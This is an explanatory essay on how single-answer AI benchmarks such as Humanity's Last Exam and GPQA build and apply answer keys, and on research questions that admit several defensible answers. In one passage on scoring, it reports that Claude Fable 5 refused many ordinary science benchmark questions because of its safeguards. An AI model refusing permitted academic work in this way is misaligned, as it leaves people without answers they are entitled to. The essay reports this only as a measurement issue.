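# Single-answer benchmarks in AI evaluation, and research questions with several acceptable answers

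## What a benchmark is and how an answer key scores it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems. In most benchmarks for language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), the builders store one correct answer for each item, and a model earns the mark if its response agrees with that answer. The stored answers make up the answer key.

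An answer key with one correct answer works well for a question about the boiling point of a compound. It is less clear what the key should contain when competent researchers defend different answers from the same evidence, as they do on many research questions. How much that matters depends on how a model's response is processed before it counts toward the score.

### One item from start to finish

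Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, prints a few sample items. One of them is about a small oval bone in the tail muscles of hummingbirds. It asks how many paired tendons the bone supports and tells the model to answer with a number. Such an item goes through five steps:

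1. An expert writes it. HLE contributors had to submit the question, the answer, a detailed rationale for the answer, the academic subject, and their own name and institution. Suppose the stored answer here is 6 (an invented figure).
2. A model responds. The evaluators send the question with standard instructions, which ask for explicit reasoning and then a final answer. The reasoning may run to pages of bird anatomy.
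3. The evaluators reduce the response to its final answer, say "six pairs".
4. A grader compares that final answer with the key. HLE's builders gave this job to o3-mini, an OpenAI model, which allows for differences of format such as a decimal in place of a fraction.
5. The verdict becomes a mark of 1 or 0, and the average of all the marks is the model's score.

Step 3 discards most of what the model wrote, so a model that reached 6 through a sound argument is then treated the same as one that guessed it. When question writers saw a model reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, HLE encouraged them to alter the question, for instance by changing the number of answer choices. This makes it less likely that a model is right by luck, but its reasoning still earns no credit.

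Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* shows HLE results in this stripped form, as a grid with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell is correct, incorrect or untested. If m₁ to m_N are a model's marks on N items, its score is

score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

so on HLE each item is worth 0.04 of a percentage point, whatever its difficulty or importance. There is no mark for an answer that is partly right, or right on one reading of the question.

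### Three ways to compare a response with the key

In **multiple-choice** questions, the model picks from a list, and the key holds the letter of the correct option. One HLE item describes a random process on a graph and asks which of five classes of graphs, A to E, always makes the process settle into a uniform distribution. The model reasons and ends with a letter, which a program then has to find in the text. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests new models, uses a regular expression (a search pattern for text) to do this, according to its method notes, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The format is attractive because comparing two letters leaves no room for judgement, but blind guessing among four options earns 25% on average.

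**Exact or numerical match.** The model writes its own answer, and a program checks whether it matches the key character for character, or is the same number within some tolerance. If the key is "0.5", a strict character comparison marks "1/2" wrong. Question writers avoid this problem by specifying the format. For example, an HLE chemistry question about a three-step reaction specifies the notation for each step, including the square brackets, so that two chemists with the same answer would type the same thing.

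A **model grader** is a language model that reads the response and the key and decides whether they mean the same thing. If the key is "acetylsalicylic acid" and the response is "aspirin", a string comparison fails the response, but a model grader should pass it because both names refer to the same compound. It should fail "salicylic acid", which is a different compound even though its name looks closer to the key. The grader only has to determine whether the response and the key name the same compound, not whether that compound is the right answer to the question.

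HLE labels 24% of its items multiple choice and the rest "exact match". The "exact match" label can mislead because o3-mini compares the answers. Those items belong with the third method.

### MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Three benchmarks come up constantly in arguments about answer keys.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. It dates from September 2020, and the leading models passed 90% by 2024, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on Codesota, a site that tracks benchmark results. The results tables that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published with their autumn 2026 models don't include MMLU, so they provide no late-2026 score for comparison.

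GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics. Its builders designed the questions to be hard to answer by searching the web. Scores usually refer to its Diamond subset of 198 questions. According to Codesota, specialists score about 65% on this subset in their own field, and experts from other fields score about 34%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 96.0% and that the five other models in the table scored between 92.6% and 95.3%.

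HLE covers more than a hundred subjects, with mathematics making up 41% of the questions. Its builders kept only questions that the models of the time failed, so early scores were low. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 scored 8.0%. The highest score in the journal version, published in January 2026, was GPT-5's 25.3%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for the new model when it could use tools, compared with 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

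Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond, the full HLE and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) under "legacy evaluations". Its main index uses a set named HLE-Diamond instead.

HLE reports a margin beside each score, such as 8.0 ± 1.1 for o1, which matches the usual formula for a 95% interval, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), with p = 0.08 and N = 2,500. GPQA Diamond has only 198 items, so the same formula gives a score of 96% a margin of about 2.7 points. The spread from 92.6% to 96.0% is about seven questions, so the order of the top models there doesn't mean much. The formula accounts only for chance in which questions ended up in the test, and it assumes that every entry in the answer key is correct.

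A score also depends on what the tester counts as an answer. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer many science questions because of its safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI got 93.18% on GPQA Diamond by having another Claude model answer the questions Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%. The questions and answer key were the same both times, so the rule for handling refusals changed the score by more than 37 points. The setup also matters on HLE. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* had Fable 5 at 55.5% in August 2026, while OpenAI lists it at 63.8% with tools.

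### Why free answers do better than multiple choice

There is a fairly serious case against the multiple-choice format, which both MMLU and GPQA use. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues (2025) showed that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks by seeing only the options, without the question. A high score may therefore partly reflect skill at spotting which option looks right, and that skill doesn't help someone who asks a question without listing possible answers.

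Answer matching, an alternative to multiple choice, keeps the question but hides the options. The model writes a free response, and a second model decides whether that response matches the reference answer in the answer key.

To test answer matching, the researchers compared it with program-verified results on mathematics problems and with their own grading of free responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They graded those responses by hand, with access to the internet and calculators. Answer matching agreed very closely with these verdicts, even when the grader was a small model of 4 billion parameters. Multiple choice agreed with them poorly, as did asking a model to judge responses without a reference answer. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek V3 reached an agreement of 0.98 when it had the reference and 0.72 when it did not. This is probably because a grader without a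 reference has to work out the answer itself, while a grader with one only has to recognise a paraphrase.

The choice of method also affects comparisons between models, since several of them changed places in the rankings once they had to answer freely.

This is good evidence that answer matching is the better way to use a key, but it is much less informative about whether one stored answer is enough. The method requires questions specific enough that all correct answers mean the same thing, and the hand-graded sets contained only such questions. If a question has two defensible answers and the key contains only one, a grader that reliably recognises paraphrases of the key will just as reliably mark the other answer wrong. Listing every correct answer in the key would help where somebody can write the full list.

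### Ground truth and the answer key

Ground truth is what is actually true, while an answer key only records what someone believed to be true. AI papers often call the stored answer "ground truth", which makes the two easy to confuse.

In the hummingbird item, the ground truth is a fact of anatomy that held before anyone wrote a question about it. The key is a numeral that one contributor typed and a few reviewers approved. If they miscounted, a model that has the anatomy right gets a 0, and nothing in the score reveals it. (Outside experts have in fact found errors in HLE's key.)

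Other items are less closely tied to facts that someone could inspect. One HLE question asks for all the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms, "based on the latest research" on a medieval tradition of pronouncing Biblical Hebrew, and it names four scholars whose research counts. Nobody can listen to medieval readers, so scholars reconstruct the pronunciation from sources such as manuscripts that transcribe it. Because the question writer named these scholars, the answer depends more on what they conclude than on how medieval readers pronounced the verse. This makes the question easier to settle, but the key now records the state of a reconstruction and could go out of date if scholars revise it.

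An answer key can also be correct but incomplete. Google DeepMind quotes a customer who tested its Gemini 4 Argon model on legal work and found that the model had gone beyond the human expert's answer key, adding a legally relevant detail that the customer's side had missed. This testimonial comes from a product page, so it is weak evidence about Gemini, but it illustrates the problem well. A person reading the response noticed the detail. An automatic comparison would have given no credit for it and might have marked the response wrong for departing from the key.

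### How to measure whether two graders agree

Nobody can consult the ground truth directly on a hard question, so studies of grading usually measure only whether two graders give the same verdicts. The graders may be a human expert and a model, or two humans.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which the two verdicts are the same. Its well-known weakness is that when nearly all the responses are correct, two graders who mark almost everything "right" will agree most of the time, even if they don't read the responses.

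Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance alone would give, considering how often each grader says "right" and "wrong". Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance. Suppose an expert and a model grader each mark the same 100 responses:

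| | Grader: right | Grader: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert: right** | 84 | 6 |
| **Expert: wrong** | 6 | 4 |

The expert and the model grader agree on 84 + 4 = 88 of the 100 responses, so p_o = 0.88. Each marks 90 responses right. Two graders marking at random at those rates would both mark a response right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both mark it wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so p_e = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Of the ten responses that the expert marked wrong, the model grader also marked four wrong.

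Suppose instead that half of the responses are bad, and the two graders agree that 44 are right and 44 are wrong, again with six disagreements in each direction. Raw agreement is still 0.88, but chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.76. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the verdicts split, and kappas from studies with very different splits are not directly comparable.

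Neither number shows who is right. Two graders who work from the same mistaken key can reach a kappa of 1.

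## Why benchmark builders want one correct answer, and how they secure it

Most published benchmarks for language models mark at least some responses by matching them to a stored answer. Builders have good practical reasons for this, but it only works when experts agree on the stored answer. Builders get that agreement largely by leaving out questions on which experts disagree.

### How common the practice is

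*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and recorded how each one scored responses. It focused mainly on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its builders say it measures. The team used keywords and a language model to narrow down about 46,000 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts then read and coded those that remained.

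| Scoring method | Share of benchmarks using it at all | Share using nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Soft match | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Language model as judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Many benchmarks combine methods, so the first column adds up to more than 100%. Soft matching also relies on a stored correct answer, but gives partial credit to answers close to it.

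These percentages are a bit rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a chance-corrected scale much like Cohen's kappa. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so the share for model judges has probably risen since. Still, neither problem seems big enough to explain the gap between 81% and 17%.

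That review counts a little-used benchmark as much as a famous one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) looks instead at ten influential benchmarks, mostly from two popular leaderboards. Nine of the ten give a response full credit or none, so a hedged answer earns nothing. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale.

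Right-or-wrong marking can still allow many correct answers. SWE-bench gives a model a fault in real software to fix, then runs the software's tests. Any fix that passes is marked correct, and two passing fixes may look nothing alike. IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions such as "do not use any commas", which countless texts do. The more relevant figure here therefore leaves out these two benchmarks. Seven of the ten require agreement with a stored answer: GPQA, HLE, MMLU-Pro, two mathematics sets and two reasoning sets.

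Newer benchmarks often give an AI agent a dataset and a research objective and let it work for hours, but the grading has changed less than the tasks. According to *OmicsBench* (2026), recent benchmarks of this kind in bioinformatics still grade only the agent's final output. They compare it with a published finding or a reproducible result, or score it with an expert-written rubric (a list of criteria with points).

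### The case for a single answer

The most obvious advantage of a single correct answer is lower cost. *GPQA*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's library of ready-made tests, lists runs in which GPT-5.1 finished all 198 Diamond questions in about two minutes and Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes. If a specialist needed ten minutes to grade each response, grading one run would take 33 hours and cost about $3,300 per model, at the roughly $100 an hour that GPQA's builders paid their experts.

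Repeated runs make hand grading even less practical. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) tested AI agents on 103 data-analysis problems in genetics and related fields, and ran each problem about 29 times per model setting, which produced around 3,000 responses for every setting.

Building the test is expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, and HLE offered $500,000 in prizes to question writers. But builders pay this once and save on grading in every run. A more serious objection to the cost argument is that cheap grading no longer requires a single answer, because a language model can also apply a rubric to a free-form response. Low cost is therefore a good argument for automated grading, but a weaker one for single answers than it was a few years ago.

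A fixed answer key should also produce about the same score whoever runs the test. Developers publish scores for their own models and have a motive to inflate them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' GPQA scores with its own standardised runs for models from 2023 to 2025. Most matched closely, and systematic overestimation seemed rare.

But the key fixes only the last step. Claude Fable 5's GPQA score, for instance, depended heavily on how refusals were handled. If the key is wrong, everyone who runs the test reproduces the error.

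An answer key leaves little room for a grader's taste, whereas someone grading essays may reward length, style or agreement with their own views. In their grading prompt for HLE, Phan and colleagues tell the model grader not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the stored one.

However, the answer key may itself reflect someone's taste. If a question asks which of two rival explanations fits the data better, the key contains the question writer's preference, and every grader will apply it. A grader told not to dispute the key also can't report that it looks wrong. For questions on which experts disagree, keeping taste out of grading seems like the weakest argument for a single answer.

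The argument from comparison is stronger. All the models are tested on the same items and scored with the same key, so some of the key's faults cancel out. Suppose 10% of the stored answers are wrong and no model matches a wrong one. A model that is right on 80% of the questions then scores 72%, and one that is right on 70% scores 63%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks higher. The argument fails when the key's faults affect models unequally. If two models give different defensible answers to a question and the key holds only one of them, only one model gets the mark.

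Finally, developers can use a stored answer to assign rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. Every attempt has to be graded, which is almost instant when there is a stored answer to check against. *Genome-Bench* (Yin, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used an automated pipeline to turn more than a decade of forum discussions about genome engineering into over 3,000 multiple-choice questions, partly because that format suits reinforcement learning. A forum thread about a failed experiment might contain three suggestions that could all work, but the multiple-choice version has only one correct option, and a model trained on it learns to look for that option.

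These arguments are older than language models. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho describes the common task framework, in which competing teams get the same task and public training data, and a referee automatically scores their systems on hidden test data. He draws on the linguist Mark Liberman, who traces the framework to speech and language research that the US defence research agency DARPA funded from the 1980s. John Pierce of Bell Labs had chaired a damning report on machine translation in 1966 and attacked speech recognition in 1969, and American funders had become wary of both fields, but they could trust an automatic score on hidden data.

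Speech recognition suited this arrangement, since people mostly agree on which words a recording contains. Translation was harder because a sentence has many good translations. BLEU, a scoring method from 2002, deals with this by letting evaluators compare a machine translation with several human translations at once.

### How expert checks produce agreement

GPQA tested agreement by having experts answer each other's questions. Two experts in the question writer's field tried each question, and over the whole collection they matched the writer's answer 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the mismatches, the expert explained afterwards what they had got wrong. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure from 65% to 74%. The 65% that Codesota gives as the specialists' score on Diamond appears to come from this test, but it describes the collection before selection.

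The Diamond subset keeps a question if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, identifiable mistake.

It's useful to work out what a rule like this does to a mixed set of questions. Take 1,000 candidate items, with invented figures:

- 600 are settled, meaning that the evidence supports one answer. Each validator matches the key with probability 0.9, because even experts slip up on hard questions.
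- 400 are contested, meaning that competent experts can defend substantively different answers on the available evidence. Each validator matches the key with probability 1/3.

If k validators work independently and all their answers must match the key, then on average n × pᵏ of n candidate items are kept, where p is the chance that one validator's answer matches.

| Validators who must match | Settled items left | Contested items left | Contested share |
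|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| 1 | 540 | 133 | 20% |
| 2 | 486 | 44 | 8% |
| 3 | 437 | 15 | 3% |

With two validators, the rule removes 356 of the 400 contested items and only 114 of the settled ones, which is a very good result if the aim is a test with a reliable answer key.

The result depends heavily on how evenly experts are split. If 60% of them favour the answer in the key, instead of a third, 144 contested items remain and make up 23% of the test. So the rule is good at removing questions that divide a field evenly, but much worse at removing those with a sizeable minority view. The remaining contested items are hard to spot because both validators agreed with the key on every one.

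That perfect agreement results from the selection. In the original example, a third expert who had not seen the 530 surviving items before would match the key on about 452 of them, or 85%. New experts therefore provide a better test of a finished benchmark than the people who helped select its items.

Phan and colleagues did run such a check on HLE. They had outside experts audit a sample of 300 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults throughout the set, and then audited another 300. After the question writers had a chance to reply, the estimated rate of expert disagreement was 15.4%. (Its closeness to the 15% in the invented example is a coincidence.)

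### Rules about what a question may ask

HLE relied more on rules about which questions to allow than on experts answering questions blind. Its instructions to reviewers required an "objectively correct, univocal answer" and ruled out personal interpretation. A question that began "Explain why..." or "Provide a theory that explains..." would usually get a score of 0, as would any question about what is ethical.

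Writers could often give a question a single answer by narrowing it. Reviewers suggested adding a date to legal questions, such as "as of 2024", and in philosophy and psychology they usually checked that the rationale cited a book, a paper or a standard theory. The question about Hebrew syllables is narrowed in a similar way, by naming the scholars whose research counts. Because a clearly closed question is hard to write at the frontier of research, some writers used multiple choice and asked for the most plausible option. Such a question can have one best answer among the options even if experts would give several different answers without them.

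Reviewers didn't have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes, so they mostly judged whether a question had the right form rather than whether its answer was correct. The organisers later invited the public to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full.

HLE's difficulty rule also makes agreement on answers harder to secure. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 of them stumped the models and went on to human review. A question with a wrong key is likely to get through, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and no model ever matched one, all 3,500 would reach the reviewers and make up 27% of what they saw. The 5% is made up, but the effect should occur in any benchmark that keeps only questions on which models' answers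 are marked wrong.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI benchmark in physics, chemistry and biology, has one set of short-answer problems in the style of science olympiads and another of more open research problems with rubrics. An independent expert read each question together with its answer or rubric and the worked solution. If the expert objected, either the expert and the writer reached a consensus or the team discarded the question. Research problems needed at least two such reviews.

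This is weaker evidence of a single answer than GPQA's blind test. A reviewer who has read a competent solution may accept it, even if they would have reached a different answer on their own. In one sample biology problem, two drugs change which form of a gene's RNA appears in cells, and the question asks what seems to drive the change. The stored answer is the speed of the enzyme that copies the gene. This inference is reasonable, but both drugs have other effects on cells, and a cautious biologist might want another experiment before accepting it.

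*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, contains 750 tasks from biology and drug discovery. Each task needed either a verifiable correct answer or agreement among at least 90% of domain experts. If ten experts judge a task, the chance that at least nine agree is about 2% when the field is evenly split between two answers, and 38% when 80% of the field favours one answer. So here too, many questions with a substantial minority view could be included.

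Liu and colleagues wanted their tasks to be ambiguous, as real research is. This can be compatible with the 90% rule if the ambiguity is in the evidence and experts still agree on what a good response would conclude. OpenAI quotes a reviewer who praised a task for having "one correct core interpretation" while rewarding answers that handled uncertainty more carefully.

### Simulating data until one answer is left

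GeneBench takes a different approach. Its builders make the data themselves, so that the data support only one answer.

Li and Ho give a good reason for not using real datasets. Real data often allow several defensible analyses, because analysts can reasonably choose different cutoffs for low-quality measurements or different statistical models. These differences add up over a long analysis. If a sound analyst makes the same choice as the answer key 90% of the time at each of six steps, they match it at all six only 53% of the time. If each difference changes the final number, a benchmark with one stored result would mark almost half of sound analyses wrong and look harder than it is.

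To avoid this, they build each problem roughly as follows:

1. They start from a common type of analysis and choose a quantity for the agent to estimate.
2. They simulate data from which a correct analysis can recover that quantity. Where several methods would normally be defensible, they plant evidence in the data that rules out all but one.
3. They run plausible but wrong analyses and check that the results land clearly away from the stored answer.
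4. They check that reasonable changes to quality cutoffs don't change the outcome.

In one problem, the solver must estimate how genetic variants would affect LDL cholesterol in 520 people if none of them took medication. Some of them take statins, which lower the measured values. People with high cholesterol were also more likely to return for the blood test, and two of the 60 variants have faulty data. In a real study, analysts could disagree about how to correct for each of these problems. Here, a separate file gives untreated cholesterol values for 100 of the people who returned, so the solver can work out the effect of the statins. The correct analysis identifies variant 42, with an effect of 9.96 mg/dL.

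The April 2026 paper said that extensive checks had verified a single defensible answer for every problem. Two months later, *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) reported that 11 outside experts had reviewed 84 problems and found unclear targets, mistakes in the reference solutions and defensible methods that the grading would have failed. Two problems had fatal flaws, and Li and Ho withdrew them. At least 53 of the remaining 82 must have come from the original GeneBench, since the new version added only 29.

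Li and Ho deserve credit for publishing this. It also suggests that builders can't reliably tell by themselves whether their question has one answer, even when they control every number in the data.

### What the filters remove

Many of the items these filters remove should be removed. If an expert disagrees with the answer key because the question leaves out a necessary fact or the writer made an arithmetic error, scoring by that key will count good responses as wrong.

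A mismatch between an expert's answer and the key looks the same whatever caused it. Li and Ho looked into each objection that reviewers raised to GeneBench-Pro problems, instead of just counting them. One prompt had left out a condition that the solution depended on, so they added it. One reference solution didn't properly implement the statistical method in its own title, so they corrected it. In a problem about mixed ancestry, a reviewer pointed out a second defensible way to summarise the results. A filter that only checks whether experts match the key might discard all three problems, including the one whose only fault was having two good answers.

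The losses also fall unevenly across subjects. FrontierScience's olympiad set leans towards physics and chemistry because, Wang and colleagues explain, questions that end in a verifiable number or expression are easier to write in those subjects. They add that making questions easy to verify often makes them less open-ended. Phan and colleagues rejected "Explain why..." questions for HLE because they couldn't evaluate the answers properly, but that grading problem doesn't make the questions any less important to researchers. They also say that a high score on HLE alone would not suggest that a model can do research autonomously.

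Rewriting a question can also remove part of the research task. One GeneBench-Pro reviewer objected that the stored answer to a problem about cause and effect in genetics depended on one particular chain of methods, which the prompt didn't specify. Li and Ho responded by stating in the prompt which quantity the agent should estimate. This makes the marking fairer, but the model no longer has to choose a suitable quantity, which is part of a researcher's job. Of the eight repairs they describe in detail, only the one to the ancestry problem widened the range of accepted answers, by changing the grading to allow the reviewer's method as well as their own.

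## The different ways a question can have several acceptable answers

The GeneBench-Pro problem about mixed ancestry had two acceptable answers because there were two defensible ways to summarise the results. Questions can have several acceptable answers for other reasons too, and a fix that works for one kind of question may be useless for another.

An item's acceptable set contains all the answers that a competent expert could defend on the available evidence, so a contested item has at least two substantively different answers in its set. Because the set depends on the available evidence, it can change when someone runs a new experiment. It can also contain false answers or leave out the true one. The philosophers Titelbaum and Kopec point out in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently* (2019) that people's evidence about the smallest bits of matter was probably very misleading for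 most of history, however rationally they interpreted it.

People often run six cases together:

| Case | Example | Would better wording leave one answer? | Can a checker mark it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer in different words | A gene with two names | There is only one already | Yes |
| Underspecified item | How many genes humans have | Yes | Yes, after rewording |
| Any one of many solutions | A way to make ibuprofen | No | Often, by testing the solution |
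| Several hypotheses fit the evidence | What *Stegosaurus* plates were for | No | It can only reject answers that the evidence rules out |
| Different standards or aims | Whether genetically modified crops raise yields | Only if it fixes the standard | Only relative to that standard |
| Open problem | The densest packing of spheres, before 1998 | No | A proof, but not a bare answer |

### One answer in different words

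HER2 and ERBB2 are names for the same gene, so they count as one answer in the acceptable set. A model grader can match them just as it matches aspirin to acetylsalicylic acid.

True but vague answers are harder to grade. "A growth factor receptor gene" describes HER2 correctly, but it also describes many other genes. Whether a grader should accept it depends on how specific an answer the question needed.

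### Underspecified items

An underspecified question can be read as several different questions. The standard study is *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which used 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. The questions came from a benchmark that earlier researchers had treated as having one answer per question. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When they found several, they rewrote the question once for each answer, changing as little as possible.

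Of the test questions, 56% were found to have more than one answer, and 16% had four or more. For example, one person asked when the first Harry Potter film came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached British and American cinemas on 16 November, so either date is correct, depending on whether "came out" means the premiere or the general release.

In a sample of 100 items, the most common problem (39%) was a reference to an event that could mean more than one thing, such as a film's release. In 27%, it was unclear what to count. For example, one anime season has 25 episodes, or 26 with a bonus episode. In 23%, a name fit more than one person or thing, such as the two American footballers called Clay Matthews. Some items had more than one problem.

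Research questions can be ambiguous in similar ways. The answer to "How many genes do humans have?" is about 20,000 if only genes that code for proteins count, and far more if genes that produce only RNA count too. Adding "protein-coding" to the question removes the ambiguity.

Min and colleagues also show how hard it is to write down a complete set of answers. They score a list of answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the listed answers that are in the reference set) with recall R (the share of the reference set that the list contains):

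F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A response that gives only the cinema release date for Harry Potter has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. When Min and colleagues compared the answers of workers who had searched separately, the average F1 was only 0.61. Other workers then reviewed and merged the lists. The researchers checked 50 of these reviews, and their own answers matched the workers' with an F1 of 0.89. People seem to mostly agree on whether an answer is valid once they see it, but seem to miss valid answers when they search alone.

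The 56% figure probably doesn't apply to expert benchmarks. People who type a search query don't know the answer, whereas a benchmark's question writers do, and reviewers check the wording of the questions. However, many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA became clear only after someone had read about the subject, so a reviewer who spends five minutes on a question could easily miss one.

Another solution is to let the model ask what the question means. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a suitable clarifying question. But most benchmarks send one question and mark one response, so a model that gave a reasonable reply such as "Do you mean only protein-coding genes?" would score 0.

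### Tasks with many valid solutions

A task can be clear and still have many correct answers. Boots, which developed ibuprofen, originally made it in six chemical steps, and a later process takes three. Both routes are correct because both produce the drug. Similarly, two different programs can sort the same list, and two different proofs can establish the same theorem.

A question writer can narrow the set of acceptable answers with more precise wording, such as "the route with the fewest steps". But this changes the task from finding a route that works to finding the shortest one, and several routes may still tie.

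*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones that have unlimited valid answers. No finite list of reference answers can cover all those answers, so the researchers excluded these clear questions when they scored response quality. That makes sense for a method that needs references, but many of these tasks are easy to mark in another way. A program can run tests on code, as in SWE-bench, and proof-checking software can verify a new formal proof. A proposed chemical synthesis is harder to check because the only sure test is to carry it out in a laboratory.

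### Evidence that leaves several hypotheses standing

*Stegosaurus* had large plates and spikes along its back and tail. Some palaeontologists think these regulated the animal's temperature, others that they were for defence, and others that they helped the animals recognise each other. Jackson and LaFore use this example in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* because the researchers share evidence and there is no reason to think any group is irrational.

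Rewording the question doesn't help much here. "Which functions does the evidence rule out?" may have a single answer, but it is a different question. A checker could mark a response wrong for picking a refuted hypothesis, but it would have no good basis for choosing among the rest. It should also accept "the evidence is inconclusive", which may be the best answer, and perhaps "more than one of these", since the plates could have had several uses. A similar question in physics is why copper-oxide materials superconduct at relatively high temperatures.

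Philosophers call a question underdetermined when the evidence doesn't settle its answer. The strong claim about underdetermination is that even all possible evidence would fail to settle which theory is true, and many philosophers reject it. The weak claim is that today's evidence fails to settle some questions. Jackson and LaFore cite the philosopher Justin Biddle, who considers this "undoubtedly true". The weak claim is enough to cause trouble for an answer key, because whoever writes the key has only today's evidence.

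### The same evidence under different standards

Researchers can also disagree about what counts as good evidence, or about which virtues matter most in a theory. Titelbaum and Kopec mention a study that traced the debate over genetically modified crops and yields to very different ideas about what kind of research could support or undermine a claim.

The best-known account of such disagreements is *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn lists five features of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). He argues that scientists share these criteria but can still apply them differently, because each is imprecise and they often conflict.

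Even when accuracy is the only criterion, two theories can each be more accurate about different facts. In the eighteenth century, chemists had two theories of burning. The older theory held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and the newer one held that they combine with oxygen. The oxygen theory explained the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which supporters of the phlogiston theory had hardly tried to do. But only the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. To choose the more accurate theory, a chemist had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

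The criteria conflicted when astronomers compared Copernicus's Sun-centred system with Ptolemy's older one. Consistency with the rest of science favoured Ptolemy, because physicists explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming that the Earth stands still. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only in that his system needed one circle per planet, instead of two, to explain the general pattern of planetary motion. Predicting a planet's position took about as much work in either system.

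Critics accused Kuhn of reducing science to "mob psychology", which seems unfair. Kuhn thinks that the criteria give scientists real reasons, and that accuracy comes closest to being decisive. In a passage quoted in a University of Washington discussion sheet, Kuhn also sees the disagreement as useful, because a new theory needs some people to develop it while others keep working on its rival. That wouldn't happen if everyone chose by the same procedure.

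A question writer can rule out multiple answers of this kind by specifying the standard, for instance by asking which theory better predicts the weights in a set of reactions. A checker could mark the answer, but the narrower question has the same drawback as the reworded GeneBench-Pro problem, because the model no longer has to make the judgement on which the chemists disagreed.

### Open problems

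In 1611, Johannes Kepler proposed that equal spheres can fill at most about 74% of space. Most mathematicians believed it, but nobody had a proof until Thomas Hales announced one in 1998. The question had one true answer throughout, and rewording it would not have made it easier to settle.

A problem can therefore be open without being contested. In 1990, there was little disagreement about the number, and a benchmark could have stored 74% as its answer. That answer would have been right, but the benchmark's builders couldn't have known that. They could have graded a proof, because experts can check a proof without knowing beforehand whether the theorem is true.

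### Two hard cases

Many research questions involve several of these cases at once. For example, the question of which experiment to run next is underspecified until someone states the aim and the budget. Even then, several experiments may be worth running, and different laboratories can run different ones.

Suppose a *Stegosaurus* team can afford one study and simply wants the most information. To keep the sums easy, assume that exactly one of the three functions is real, and that each study gives a certain yes or no about one function. If a researcher gives that function probability p, the expected information in bits is

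−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.5. A researcher who gives temperature control 50%, recognition 30% and defence 20% expects 1 bit from the temperature study and 0.88 bits from the recognition study. A colleague with the first two probabilities swapped should choose the recognition study. They have the same goal and use the same formula, but disagreement about the hypotheses carries over into their choice of experiment.

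A checker could reject a study whose result would be the same under every hypothesis, but it could not easily rank the reasonable studies. Running the chosen study doesn't show whether it was a good choice either, because a well-chosen study can have a disappointing result.

Judging whether a result is important is harder still. Importance depends on whom the result should matter to and how much they value, say, practical use or theoretical depth. It also depends on discoveries not yet made. According to Kuhn, Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it drastically, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. A referee who judged it by accuracy in 1543 could reasonably have called it unimportant.

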